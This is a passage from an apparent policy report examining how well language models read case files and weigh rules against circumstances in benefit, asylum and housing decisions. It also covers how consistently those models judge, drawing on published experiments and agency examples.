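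The missed notes had a different cause. One parent's plan included taking up mental health services. A later note recorded that she was in a hospital, named only by an acronym, that staff had put her on a "Form 1", and that she was now staying voluntarily. The model did not connect this with mental health care. A local caseworker would have done so at once, and the note was probably among the most important in the file. A larger model, or a glossary in the prompt, would probably fix this error, and the researchers expect better prompts and added reference material to help.

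Better models will not settle what counts as relevant. One family's plan called for the parents to work with a mediator, but they fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself, outside her normal duties. The researchers asked colleagues at the agency whether her notes showed work on the plan. The colleagues said that a manager might not think so, since mediation was not her job, but that caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. A model has to give one answer, which the agency would then treat as a fact about the family.

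The plans also went out of date. In the longest cases, notes had less and less to do with the plan as new problems arose. A parent who was supposed to be improving contact with a child might be under house arrest and unable to visit. A tool that kept only the notes matching the plan would drop the house arrest, which is the first thing a new caseworker would need to know. The model tended to accept too many notes, which would partly protect against this. But it was asked about progress, so a wrong "yes" could make a family in crisis look as if it were following its plan.

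The same danger exists wherever an agency tells a model in advance what to look for. If a prompt asks for an asylum claimant's stated reason for leaving, the model may omit a reason that came up later in the interview, or one that the claimant did not know was grounds for protection. An attentive reader is valuable partly because they notice facts that nobody asked about.

Moon and colleagues had more encouraging results when they asked the model to label each note by theme, using a list that included health, custody and conflict. In short cases, notes on the main plan-related themes became more common as the case went on. In the longest cases, health, custody and criminal matters outside the plan took up more of the notes. The researchers' own reading supported these patterns, but they only spot-checked the theme labels and give no error rate. Errors in single notes matter less when looking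 for a trend across thousands, so the labels may be accurate enough for a supervisor who wants to know which of 25 long cases have drifted from their plans, but not for a caseworker who needs to know what happened to one mother on a particular day.

### Records that already contain the answer

An agency has thousands of past decisions with known results, which makes them convenient for testing whether a model can read a claim properly, but such tests can go wrong. Disputed claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays people injured at work, show how. In North Carolina, an official called a deputy commissioner hears the dispute and writes a decision that lists the issues, sets out findings of fact, draws legal conclusions, and makes or refuses an award.

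A researcher could give a model only the list of issues in a case and have it predict who won. This would be a real prediction, because both sides know the issues before the hearing. But a line such as "whether the plaintiff's back injury arose from his employment" contains almost nothing of what the worker said. A model that predicted well from such lines would mostly have learned which types of dispute workers tend to win and, much like a form, would reduce the claimant to a member of a category.

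The findings of fact contain far more of the story, so a model should be able to predict the result from them more often. But the deputy commissioner wrote them after hearing the evidence, as part of justifying the result. A commissioner who did not believe the worker will record that his account changed between the accident report and the hearing. One who did believe him may leave out the discrepancy or explain it. The findings also omit whatever the commissioner thought irrelevant, including facts that another commissioner might have relied on. A high score on this test could show that the model follows the reasoning of a decision, but not that it would have found the same facts in the testimony.

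Other official records have this problem to some degree. Caseworkers wrote the Canadian notes, and families might describe the same visits differently. The published refugee decisions that Rehaag's model classified contain the tribunal's version of each claimant's story. That version is enough to show when someone claimed and on what grounds, but an explanation the tribunal ignored would leave little trace in the data.

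A fairer test would start from the evidence the official had before writing the decision, such as the testimony, the medical records and the accident report. Two people could separately mark the facts that matter, which would also show how much careful readers disagree. The researcher could then check which of those facts the model kept, and whether it made more errors with accounts told out of order or through an interpreter. These files are longer and more private than finished decisions, and marking them takes expert time, so researchers will be tempted to keep using the decisions.

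## Whether models weigh circumstances against rules

A model that kept all ten of the facts that bear on the care worker's claim would still have to weigh them. If the agency's guidance says that people who quit for family reasons do not normally qualify, somebody has to judge whether a father's stroke, a request for day shifts and two letters to the manager justify an exception.

In the first experiments on choices of this kind, models behaved as formalists, deciding by the stated rule and giving little weight to sympathy or fairness in the particular case. But some of those experiments measured something other than discretion, and newer models seem less rigid.

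### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case before an international tribunal. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case. The defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which had no bearing on the legal question, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with a precedent. The precedent was weak, so judges had some room to depart from it.

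Spamann and Klöhn later put the case to law students. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) compares 91 students with 31 judges and reports that the students followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy but not by the precedent.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which decided like the students. They then tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

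This result is weaker evidence about discretion than it first appears, because the defendant's character was legally irrelevant. Spamann and Klöhn call its influence on the judges bias. A good adjudicator would likewise ignore whether the care worker seems likeable, but would consider her father's stroke, because the words "good cause" make it relevant. GPT-4o was right not to be swayed by the defendant's character, but the result doesn't show whether it would give proper weight to a fact that the law requires it to consider.

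GPT-4o's heavy reliance on a weak precedent is more worrying, because someone with discretion has to recognise when an earlier decision should not control the present one. The judges are a doubtful model of how to do this, though, since they were influenced by the defendant's character rather than the precedent.

Posner and Saran note that few people would consider the students qualified to be judges, and they leave open whether the model's formalism makes it a better or worse judge. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner suggested that the formalism arises because models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which give formal reasons and leave out whatever else influenced the judge (reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). A model trained on an agency's decision letters could learn the same formalism.

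### What counted as a correct answer

In the second experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the damages from an ordinary car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The court sat either in Wyoming, where a rule applies the law of the place of the accident, or in South Dakota, where a standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers read that standard as favoring the law of the state where both parties lived.

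In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Like the original study, they counted any departure from the law as an error. That is reasonable for Wyoming's rule, but for South Dakota's standard, someone first has to decide what the standard requires. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who reached the other result may have been using the discretion the standard allows. GPT-5 complied fully under both the rule and the standard. The judges complied somewhat more often under the rule, although the difference could be due to chance.

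A score of 52% could come from random guessing or from either of two habits. Judges who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. Judges who always gave the victim full compensation would be right whenever the applicable law had no cap on damages, which is also about half the time.

Klerman and Spamann report that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to decide by the older rule. This was probably inertia. In an earlier draft, they also found that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Those judges may have believed that injured people should be compensated, which is close to what people mean by equity, but a judge has no authority to ignore a valid cap. GPT-5's perfect score therefore shows that it follows the law better than the judges did,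 but it is little evidence of how GPT-5 would use discretion that the law does give.

The 61 judges also showed no sympathy effect. The contrast between soft-hearted judges and strict models rests on the earlier group of 31.

### Law or justice

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested the conflict between rules and fairness more directly. In six experiments, they gave short written cases to laypeople, to legal professionals including judges, and to three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiments produced about 50,000 decisions.

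People balanced legal rules against justice. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice in their decisions and reasons, and models told to do justice disregarded the legal rules. The models also varied far less than people did.

An unemployment claim requires applying the earnings requirement as a rule and weighing the care worker's reasons for quitting in the same decision. A model that can only switch between these two modes would handle one part badly, whichever mode it was instructed to use.

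Katz and Zamir tried several ways to make the models less formalistic. Requiring them to give reasons and supplying precedents had little effect, though both influence people. Telling the models to consider their sympathy for the parties helped somewhat, as did asking them to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case themselves. Even then, the models remained far more rigid than people.

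The result for precedents is discouraging for agencies, because attaching a file of past decisions is the obvious way to teach a model how officials use their discretion. The result for predictions is more hopeful, because it suggests that the models had learned that judges sometimes depart from the rules but did not use this knowledge when asked to apply the law.

A related experiment concerned contracts. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a page about Katz's research, reports that people sometimes give up their rights, or even share a loss, when the other party is in real hardship. But GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally correct. If a model already treats full repayment as fair, telling it to be fair will not help a claimant who asks an agency to waive an overpayment.

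### Reasonableness without circumstances

"Reasonable" is probably the most common standard in law, and "good cause" often depends on what a reasonable worker would have done. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* is a Duke University study in which Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered every question 20 times, giving only a number. The researchers also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts and half ideal ones.

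The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones but varied less. The spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions. Nearly every model gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord, and most gave $50 as a reasonable price for a permit to demonstrate in a park. Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a legal standard as a rule. But the models disagreed more than people did about how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal.

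Some of the typical answers differed too:

| Question | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

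Patel and colleagues think the models may lean towards governments and companies, though the questions were not designed to detect this. They also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated.

They think models are unlikely to have simply found the answers in their training data. That is doubtful for some questions. US immigration law sets a standard removal period of 90 days, and 24 hours is a common notice period in state landlord laws. A model that gives these numbers may be repeating a rule it has read, whereas most people answer from their sense of what is fair.

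The study could not test how models weigh circumstances, because its questions described none. A model that gives 24 hours as reasonable notice might well accept ten minutes if a pipe had burst. The answers show what a model assumes when it knows little about a case. If a claimant writes only that she had to quit to look after her father, the model may rely on an assumption that nobody at the agency chose about how long a reasonable worker would wait for different shifts.

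*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a similar concern about judges who ask chatbots what a legal term means. One US appeals judge asked about "landscaping" in a dispute over whether an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. A judge who asks this kind of question assumes that there is one correct answer and the model can supply it. An agency that asks a model whether the care worker had good cause makes the same assumption. The agency would learn more by asking for the best argument on each side.

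### Newer models and criminal cases

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tested later models on real criminal cases. They collected 256 cases from 18 countries and used 128 in the evaluation. Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One gave the court's actual decision, one applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one argued from the story on grounds the law does not support. Each model received the evidence, background, possible statutes and comparable precedents, then decided the charge, outcome and sentence. The researchers checked which of the three judgments its result was closest to.

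| Model | Closest to the court's decision | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models departed from the court's decision 53 times, and in 39 of those cases they were too rigid. Their formalism has declined and now appears in a small share of cases. The open-weight models erred mostly in the other direction. This is a problem for agencies whose privacy rules keep claimants' records on their own machines, as in Colorado, because the models they can use may give too much weight to a persuasive story.

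These results are much more favourable to models than Katz and Zamir's, and newer models probably explain only part of the difference. A sentencing judge usually chooses within a range that the statute allows, so taking account of circumstances rarely means going against a rule. The measure also compares only results, so a model could match the court for the wrong reasons. Finally, the cases were public, so a model might have recognised one from news reports even though the researchers changed the participants' names.

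Tu and colleagues also built a system around the Qwen model that establishes each element of the offence separately, then consults a library of patterns from past cases that link circumstances to outcomes. This raised the model's matches with the court from 70 to 109. Their figures hardly support their claim that, without the library, the system's errors drift towards the statute's default outcome. Removing the library reduced matches to 105, while rigid errors rose from 12 to 14 and unsupported ones from 7 to 9. The library may have helped a little, but the fact-finding step seems to have helped more, since removing that step instead left 100 matches.

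Sentencing research from the University of Haifa is also favourable. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that, with suitable prompts, models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The average is a sensible benchmark for ordinary cases but a poor one for discretion, because the only judge who noticed something unusual and showed leniency would count as the least accurate.

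### Instructions or ability

One defence of the models is that their formalism came from the instructions. In Katz and Zamir's study, justice affected the models' answers when they were told to do justice but not when they were told to follow the law, so they could evidently recognise both. Asking for a prediction also changed their answers. Earlier research had found that models' ratings of rule violations depend on a rule's purpose as well as its text.

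The failed prompts are weaker evidence against this reply than they seem. Posner and Saran were trying to make GPT-4o behave like judges who had been swayed by an irrelevant fact, and a model that does not do so is arguably behaving well. Telling a model to consider its sympathy for a party is also different from explaining a rule's purpose and when officials may depart from it.

The reply is probably right about recent commercial models. Their results on criminal cases suggest that they can consider circumstances when the law calls for it and they have the relevant material. Depending so heavily on the instruction is still a serious weakness. People in Katz and Zamir's experiments gave some weight to justice even when their task was to apply the law. A human adjudicator may make up for a badly written manual in the same way, but a model seems less likely to do so.

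### One claim and three prompts

Suppose that the agency's guidance accepts family care as good cause only with a doctor's certificate, but lets officials make exceptions. The care worker has no certificate. If the prompt tells the model to follow the guidance, the experiments suggest that it will probably refuse her. If the prompt tells it to do what is fair, it will probably pay her, but it might also pay someone who had not earned enough to qualify. A third prompt could explain the standard:

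> By law, people who quit with good cause are entitled to benefit. The law is meant to protect those who lost a job they tried to keep. We ask for a doctor's certificate to confirm that a relative needs care. Officials have accepted hospital papers instead, but they have refused benefit to people who left without asking for different hours. List the facts for and against an exception, and what you still need to ask.

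With these instructions, a good model should ask for the father's hospital papers and a copy of the request for day shifts, and recommend payment if both arrive. Since Katz and Zamir found that precedents barely moved the models they tested, the agency should check that this happens. It could use a counterfactual test, which means running the same claim twice with one detail changed. Starting from a version of the claim that includes the hospital papers and the written request, it could try these changes:

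| Version of the claim | Sound decision | Formalist model | Model led by sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital papers, no certificate | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| The same, but she never asked for day shifts | Probably refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| The same as the first, but her letter is curt | Pay | Refuse | May refuse |
| The same as the first, but she earned too little to qualify | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

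A formalist model would get the second and fourth versions right for the wrong reason, so an agency that tested only refusals would miss the problem. The agency should also test an exception that the prompt does not mention. For example, if the hospital has lost its records, a letter from the district nurse who visits the father would serve the same purpose. A model that rejects the letter because officials have only ever accepted hospital papers is treating the list of exceptions as another rule.

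The choice of prompt also determines who holds the discretion. The first prompt leaves it with whoever wrote the guidance. The second doesn't define "fair", so much of the discretion passes to the company that trained the model. The third gives most of it to the official who described the law's purpose and picked the past exceptions.

The adjudicator keeps some discretion under the third prompt if she is free to disagree with the model. She is also the person most likely to make an exception for the first time. The hospital papers are in the prompt only because an official once accepted them without a precedent. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said of close calls in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." An agency could leave such decisions to a person by having the model refer a claim to the adjudicator whenever no listed exception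 clearly covers it, and then adding her decision and reasons to the list.

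## How consistent model judgments are

An agency that keeps adding exceptions to a prompt relies on the model to treat the next similar claim the same way. People who want models to decide claims also expect them to produce less noise (unwanted variation between decisions on the same facts) than officials do. Officials' decisions vary enough that this is a fairly easy standard to beat.

### How much depends on the official

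In San Francisco's immigration court, one judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8% over the six years to August 2025. The figures are from *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) by TRAC, a nonprofit project that analyses US government records. Differences between courts may reflect who lives nearby, but the government says it assigns cases randomly within each court. Judges in the same court should therefore see roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, as TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) explains.

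If two judges do see the same mix of claims, the gap between their grant rates is the smallest share of claims on which they could disagree. For the two San Francisco judges, that share is 92%. However, they have the highest and lowest grant rates in a court of about 50 judges, and some judges handle specialised caseloads. In Omaha, the highest and lowest rates among three judges were only 6.5 percentage points apart in the 2024 figures.

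As early as 2007, *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag) described this pattern in asylum decisions. It argued that the most important moment in many asylum cases is when a clerk assigns the case to a judge. It also reported that an applicant's chances depended strongly on having a lawyer and on the judge's gender and previous career.

Canadian figures adjust for the claimant's country. Rehaag (2025), in *2024 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition Rates*, calculated an expected acceptance rate for each tribunal member from the average rates for their claimants' countries. One member with an expected rate of 70.3% accepted 3.3% of claims, while another with an expected rate of 71.4% accepted every claim. The Immigration and Refugee Board (2026) replies that members' caseloads differ by region and language, and Rehaag adds that some members decide more of the strong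 claims that the tribunal can accept without a hearing. These differences probably explain part of the spread, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

US disability judges vary about as much. Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics* lists approval rates from 8.6% to 98.2% among 1,000 judges in the year to July 2026, without adjusting for differences in the claims they heard. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that claimants with a representative won at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Agencies can reduce such variation, but doing so takes staff time that could be spent clearing claims. GAO reports that the Social Security Administration cut back two of its five quality reviews in 2016 for this reason.

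### Four things to check

A model can be consistent in one respect and erratic in another. An agency could check four things with the care worker's claim:

| Kind of consistency | Check |
|---|---|
| Across repeated runs | Give the same model the same file and prompt ten times |
| Across wordings | Ask "Did she have good cause?" and then "Should we refuse her for lack of good cause?" |
| Across models | Give the file to another company's model, or to the next version of the same one |
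| With an accepted standard | Compare the result with what the law and the agency's guidance require |

The figures for asylum and disability judges are most comparable to the check across models, since both compare different deciders. The first check is hard to run on people, because an adjudicator who sees the same file twice will probably remember it.

The last check needs a question with a right answer, and questions about "good cause" often don't have one. Questions in contract law sometimes do. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) uses questions where lawyers agree that the aim is to find the term the parties would have written, and compares interpretations with the parties' actual intent. A benefits agency could do something similar with claims that several experienced adjudicators had independently decided the same way.

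### Choosing between two households in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind on a real public service. They started with ten published pairs of households, described by data such as income, disability and number of children. For each pair, a model had to give one household transitional housing and the other a place in an emergency shelter. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, made each choice ten times.

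Each model judged consistently when shown the same pair of households again. Across different pairs, though, it sometimes favoured the household at greater risk of returning to homelessness and sometimes the one at lower risk. Lay people did much the same in an earlier experiment. When the models had only risk estimates, each followed one principle. Seven favoured the lower-risk household, and GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always favoured the higher-risk one.

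Testing only a single case repeatedly would therefore have overstated how consistently these models applied a principle. The researchers did not tell any model which principle to follow, and a household's result depended partly on which model they used.

### From pairs to a ranking

A homelessness service has to rank hundreds of households. Pokharel and colleagues tested language models on this task using real questionnaire answers from 2021 to 2024. The data were confidential and had to stay on the researchers' own computers, so they used two small open-weight models, LLaMA-3 8B and DeepSeek 7B.

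Models rank long lists badly, so the researchers again asked about two households at a time. The 325 single adults form 52,650 possible pairs, and the researchers sampled about 40% of them. They ranked the households from these choices using Rank Centrality, a method that treats each choice as a step from the losing household to the winning one. It ranks households by the share of time a random walk along these steps would spend at each. That share is higher for households that often win, especially against other frequent winners.

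The researchers ran the whole process twice for each model and compared the two orders using Spearman's correlation:

*Spearman's correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of households. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Take five invented households:

| Household | Rank in run 1 | Rank in run 2 | Difference | Squared |
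|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 96 ÷ 120, or 0.2. If the service has two places in transitional housing, A and B would get them based on the first run, but C and D would get them based on the second.

Most of the actual correlations were about as low as this:

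| Group | Households | LLaMA-3 8B, run 1 and run 2 | DeepSeek 7B, run 1 and run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

DeepSeek's two rankings of young people were no more alike than expected by chance. The questions that most influenced each ranking mostly changed between runs, and they often included ones the person had not answered.

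The models' rankings correlated weakly, from −0.20 to 0.22, with the two official scores used in St. Louis, the VI-SPDAT and a medical frailty score. The models were also no better than the scores at predicting who received intensive housing help. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the VI-SPDAT scored about 0.69 for single adults, LLaMA 0.62 and DeepSeek no more than 0.52. For families and young people, the official scores and the models were all close to guessing. Caseworkers can only offer housing that is available at the time, so no ranking could have predicted their decisions very well.

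### How much the St. Louis result proves

An ambiguous prompt is a simpler explanation than poor judgment for the gap between the models and the official scores. The prompt asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing but did not say that the community puts the most vulnerable first, so a model could favour households likely to do well and still follow the prompt. LLaMA's rankings had a slight negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT in all six comparisons, which fits this explanation, but the correlations are too weak to confirm it.

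The prompt stayed the same between runs, so a missing instruction less easily explains why the results differed. Sampling different pairs each time would add some variation, but each single adult appeared in about 130 comparisons, which should be enough for a consistent judge to produce a fairly stable ranking.

The main reason for caution is that both models are tiny by current standards, and the larger models were consistent in the ten-pair test. The ranking also used coded questionnaire answers, so it did not test how models judge a person's own account. A model might distinguish two households more easily if the input described how each had lost its home.

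The same team has since looked more closely at rankings. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, distinguish changes between runs from contradictions within a run. A model contradicts itself if it prefers household A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no order can respect all three choices. They measure this as follows:

*coefficient of consistency = 1 − (circles found ÷ most circles possible)*

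Five households can produce at most five such circles, so a model that produces two of them gets a score of 0.6. An agency can calculate this score from comparisons it has already made, without knowing the right order.

The team tested Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on homeless households and emergency-room patients. Llama's answers contradicted each other least, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs, so an agency that checked only one of these could have picked a model that did worse on the other. In the extreme case, a program that shuffles the households at random and answers every comparison from that order would never give contradictory answers within a run, but would produce a new order each time.

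### Nine wordings of one question

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tests whether a model's answer changes when the question is reworded. The researchers gave 15 models 138 short scenarios about whether an insurance policy covered a loss, and asked about each one in nine ways. For example, they asked whether the loss was covered, whether the model agreed that it was covered, or which of two statements was correct.

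In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave each answer at least once. The rate at which Llama 70B found people covered changed by more than 40 percentage points when a negation was added to one form of the question.

The headline figure makes the larger models look worse than they were, because a single different answer among the nine wordings counted as inconsistency. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Some wordings were also hard for people to follow, such as asking whether one disagrees that somebody is not covered. The researchers chose older models with little training beyond the basic stage because judges and scholars had argued that training on huge amounts of text qualified models to explain ordinary language. Current commercial models have had much more training in following instructions.

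Three small models each gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, is a close relative of the models used in Colorado and St. Louis, and it found nobody covered. An agency that ran each claim through that model twice would find no differences between the results.

An agency normally settles on one wording for its prompt, so a claimant would see only one answer. But an official who writes "Should we refuse her?" instead of "Should we pay her?" may unknowingly change the result of close claims. Before using a prompt, the agency could test several fair wordings on old claims and look closely at the claims where the answer changes.

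### What current models do

Models from 2026 are much more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same moral verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten reworded pairs. Ten pairs are too few to give a precise rate, but verdicts changed far less often than in the insurance test, where changes were nearly universal.

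Steadiness does not make answers correct. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), researchers asked models three fixed questions about each of ten contracts and repeated the requests. These are four of the results:

| Model | Correct answers | Answers that changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 4% |

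GPT-5.6 Terra was as consistent as the other models, but it got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, and much of its consistency came from repeating mistakes.

Models from different companies agree with each other less than each agrees with itself. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) covers six models that applied written rules to Korean support dialogues. Each model's agreement with itself across three identical requests, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. Agreement between companies' models averaged 0.55 when the rules were in Korean and 0.71 when they were in English. Asking for reasons before the verdict raised these averages to 0.64 and 0.78.

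In 36 of the cases in that test, the client's situation fell under an exception to the rule, but the client mentioned it only indirectly. Depending on the model, between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. The care worker's case is similar, because she writes "I would have stayed if they had given me days" without saying outright that she was available for other work. Whether that counts may depend on which company supplies the agency's model.

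A single model can still give inconsistent answers about contested legal wording. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models whether a checker could settle particular regulatory requirements, then reworded the requirements without changing their meaning. Some models, including Claude Sonnet, contradicted their earlier answers. The paper classes half to two-thirds of regulatory text as contested in this way, so an agency should not assume that a model will judge its regulations as consistently as everyday moral questions.

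### Why both kinds of result can be true

In Katz and Zamir's experiments, models showed far less noise than people. That seems to conflict with St. Louis and the insurance test, but the three results fit together if a model has a certain chance of giving each answer. Suppose that, with one prompt, it would say "pay" on a share *p* of runs. Then:

*chance that two runs agree = p² + (1 − p)²*

If *p* is 0.99, two runs agree 98% of the time. If *p* is 0.8, they agree 68% of the time, and if it is 0.5, they agree half the time.

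Katz and Zamir's larger models were clearly instructed to follow the law or to do justice, which probably pushed *p*, the probability of a given answer, close to 0 or 1. The small St. Louis models had to choose between many similar households without a stated principle, so *p* was probably near 0.5 for many of their choices. Rewording a question can move *p* from 0.95 to 0.05, in which case the model answers consistently under each wording but gives opposite answers to the two.

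*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a specialised model that gives a probability for each verdict, by running it five times on the same grading tasks. On chemistry answers, about 3% of verdicts changed at least once, all of them in close cases, where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. Jev was grading answers rather than deciding claims, but if the same pattern held for claims, an agency could run each one several times and send those with mixed results to an adjudicator.

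Agencies may instead be tempted to adjust a model's settings so that it nearly always returns its likeliest answer. The care worker would then get the same decision on every run, even if the model gave approval and refusal almost equal probability, and nobody would know that the decision was close. Repeated runs also do not reveal errors that the model makes every time.

### When every claim gets the same mistake

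Consistency therefore has a drawback that an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Its adjudicators get 10,000 wrong, in various ways, and a model would get only 5,000 wrong. But suppose 1,000 of the model's mistakes are refusals of people who sent a district nurse's letter because the hospital had lost their records. The model would refuse all 1,000, while the adjudicators would have paid some of them.

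Disagreement between officials also helps to expose errors. If one adjudicator accepts nurses' letters and another rejects them, a refused claimant's lawyer can point to the difference and ask which is right. If a model rejects all such letters, the refusals look like settled policy. But an agency that discovers the mistake can correct the prompt once and rerun every affected claim, which it could never do with hundreds of adjudicators. Michigan's false fraud accusations show how much harm a repeated error can do before it is corrected.

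Appeals depend on a second opinion that can differ from the first. Rehaag reports that in Canada, 30.6% of refugee claimants' appeals decided on the merits in 2024 succeeded. If a model made the first decision, running it again would mostly reproduce the same answer, and another company's model may not be much more independent.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers. Where the marking rules left a point open, two examiners shared one reading and the third had another, and both readings were coherent. Twenty-two of the models came close to the reading the two examiners shared, and none consistently adopted the third examiner's. A panel of these models would have looked independent and nearly unanimous, but it would have left out a reasonable reading of the rules.

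Something similar may happen with disability benefits. In Poland, boards that include doctors, psychologists and social workers decide whether a person needs constant or long-term help because they cannot meet their "basic life needs" alone. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave invented cases of conditions such as autism and ADHD to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered every case three times.

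The models and the physicians granted support less often than the psychologists did. Their judgments treated basic needs mainly as survival and self-care, with less attention to communication and social life. An autistic man who can wash and cook but cannot explain his symptoms to a doctor might qualify on the broader view and fail on the narrower one. On a board with both professions, members can argue about which view the law intends. Replacing the board with one model would make decisions uniform, but it would also apply the narrower view to everyone.

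Wodziński and colleagues also found no significant relationship, for either people or models, between ratings of how well a person functioned and decisions about support. This is worrying for both, although a study with seven models and 35 volunteers could miss a moderate relationship. Neither the order of the information nor an irrelevant photograph significantly affected either group.

Efforts to make people more consistent can also move all decisions in one direction. From 2010, the Social Security Administration gave disability judges new training, software and feedback on common errors. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023) report in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment* that the share of claims approved at hearings fell by 22 percentage points around the same time. Some earlier approvals may have been too generous, but greater consistency does not establish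 that the lower approval rate was right.

US asylum decisions are an even clearer example of consistency that does not help applicants. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026. Most judges who had served since 2021 were refusing a larger share than before. As refusal rates approach 100%, judges' decisions necessarily become more alike.

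Adjudicators could disagree more if models only assisted them. Even if a tool like Colorado's makes the quality of their questions more consistent, different adjudicators still weigh the answers.

### Old models in live systems

The St. Louis rankings may still be relevant, even though leading models have improved quickly, because agencies often run older or smaller models. The UK's asylum summaries reportedly use GPT-4o, which was almost two years old when the summaries came into general use. Colorado built its tool on a small open model because of privacy rules.

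*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about legal decision tools. Closed commercial models usually score higher on standard tests, but users of these tools are likely to prefer open-weight models, partly for security. Replacing an open model with a better one takes money and new tests, and an agency that has just finished a long approval process may delay the switch. A result from 2024 or 2025 can therefore still apply to a system that decides or summarises claims today.

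Upgrading a model can also make decisions inconsistent. If an agency changes models on 1 June, two carers who left the same home for the same reasons could get different results because one applied in May and the other in June. The agency should run old claims through both versions before the change and examine every claim where the results differ.

An agency also needs to know when the model has changed. The researchers who tested Jev requested the "latest" version, and their main runs did not record which version answered, so they had to rely on a separate check from the same day to identify it. An agency that did the same could not tell a refused claimant which version had handled her claim, and might be unable to rerun the claim under the same conditions.

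## How far nationality, race, gender and language change the result

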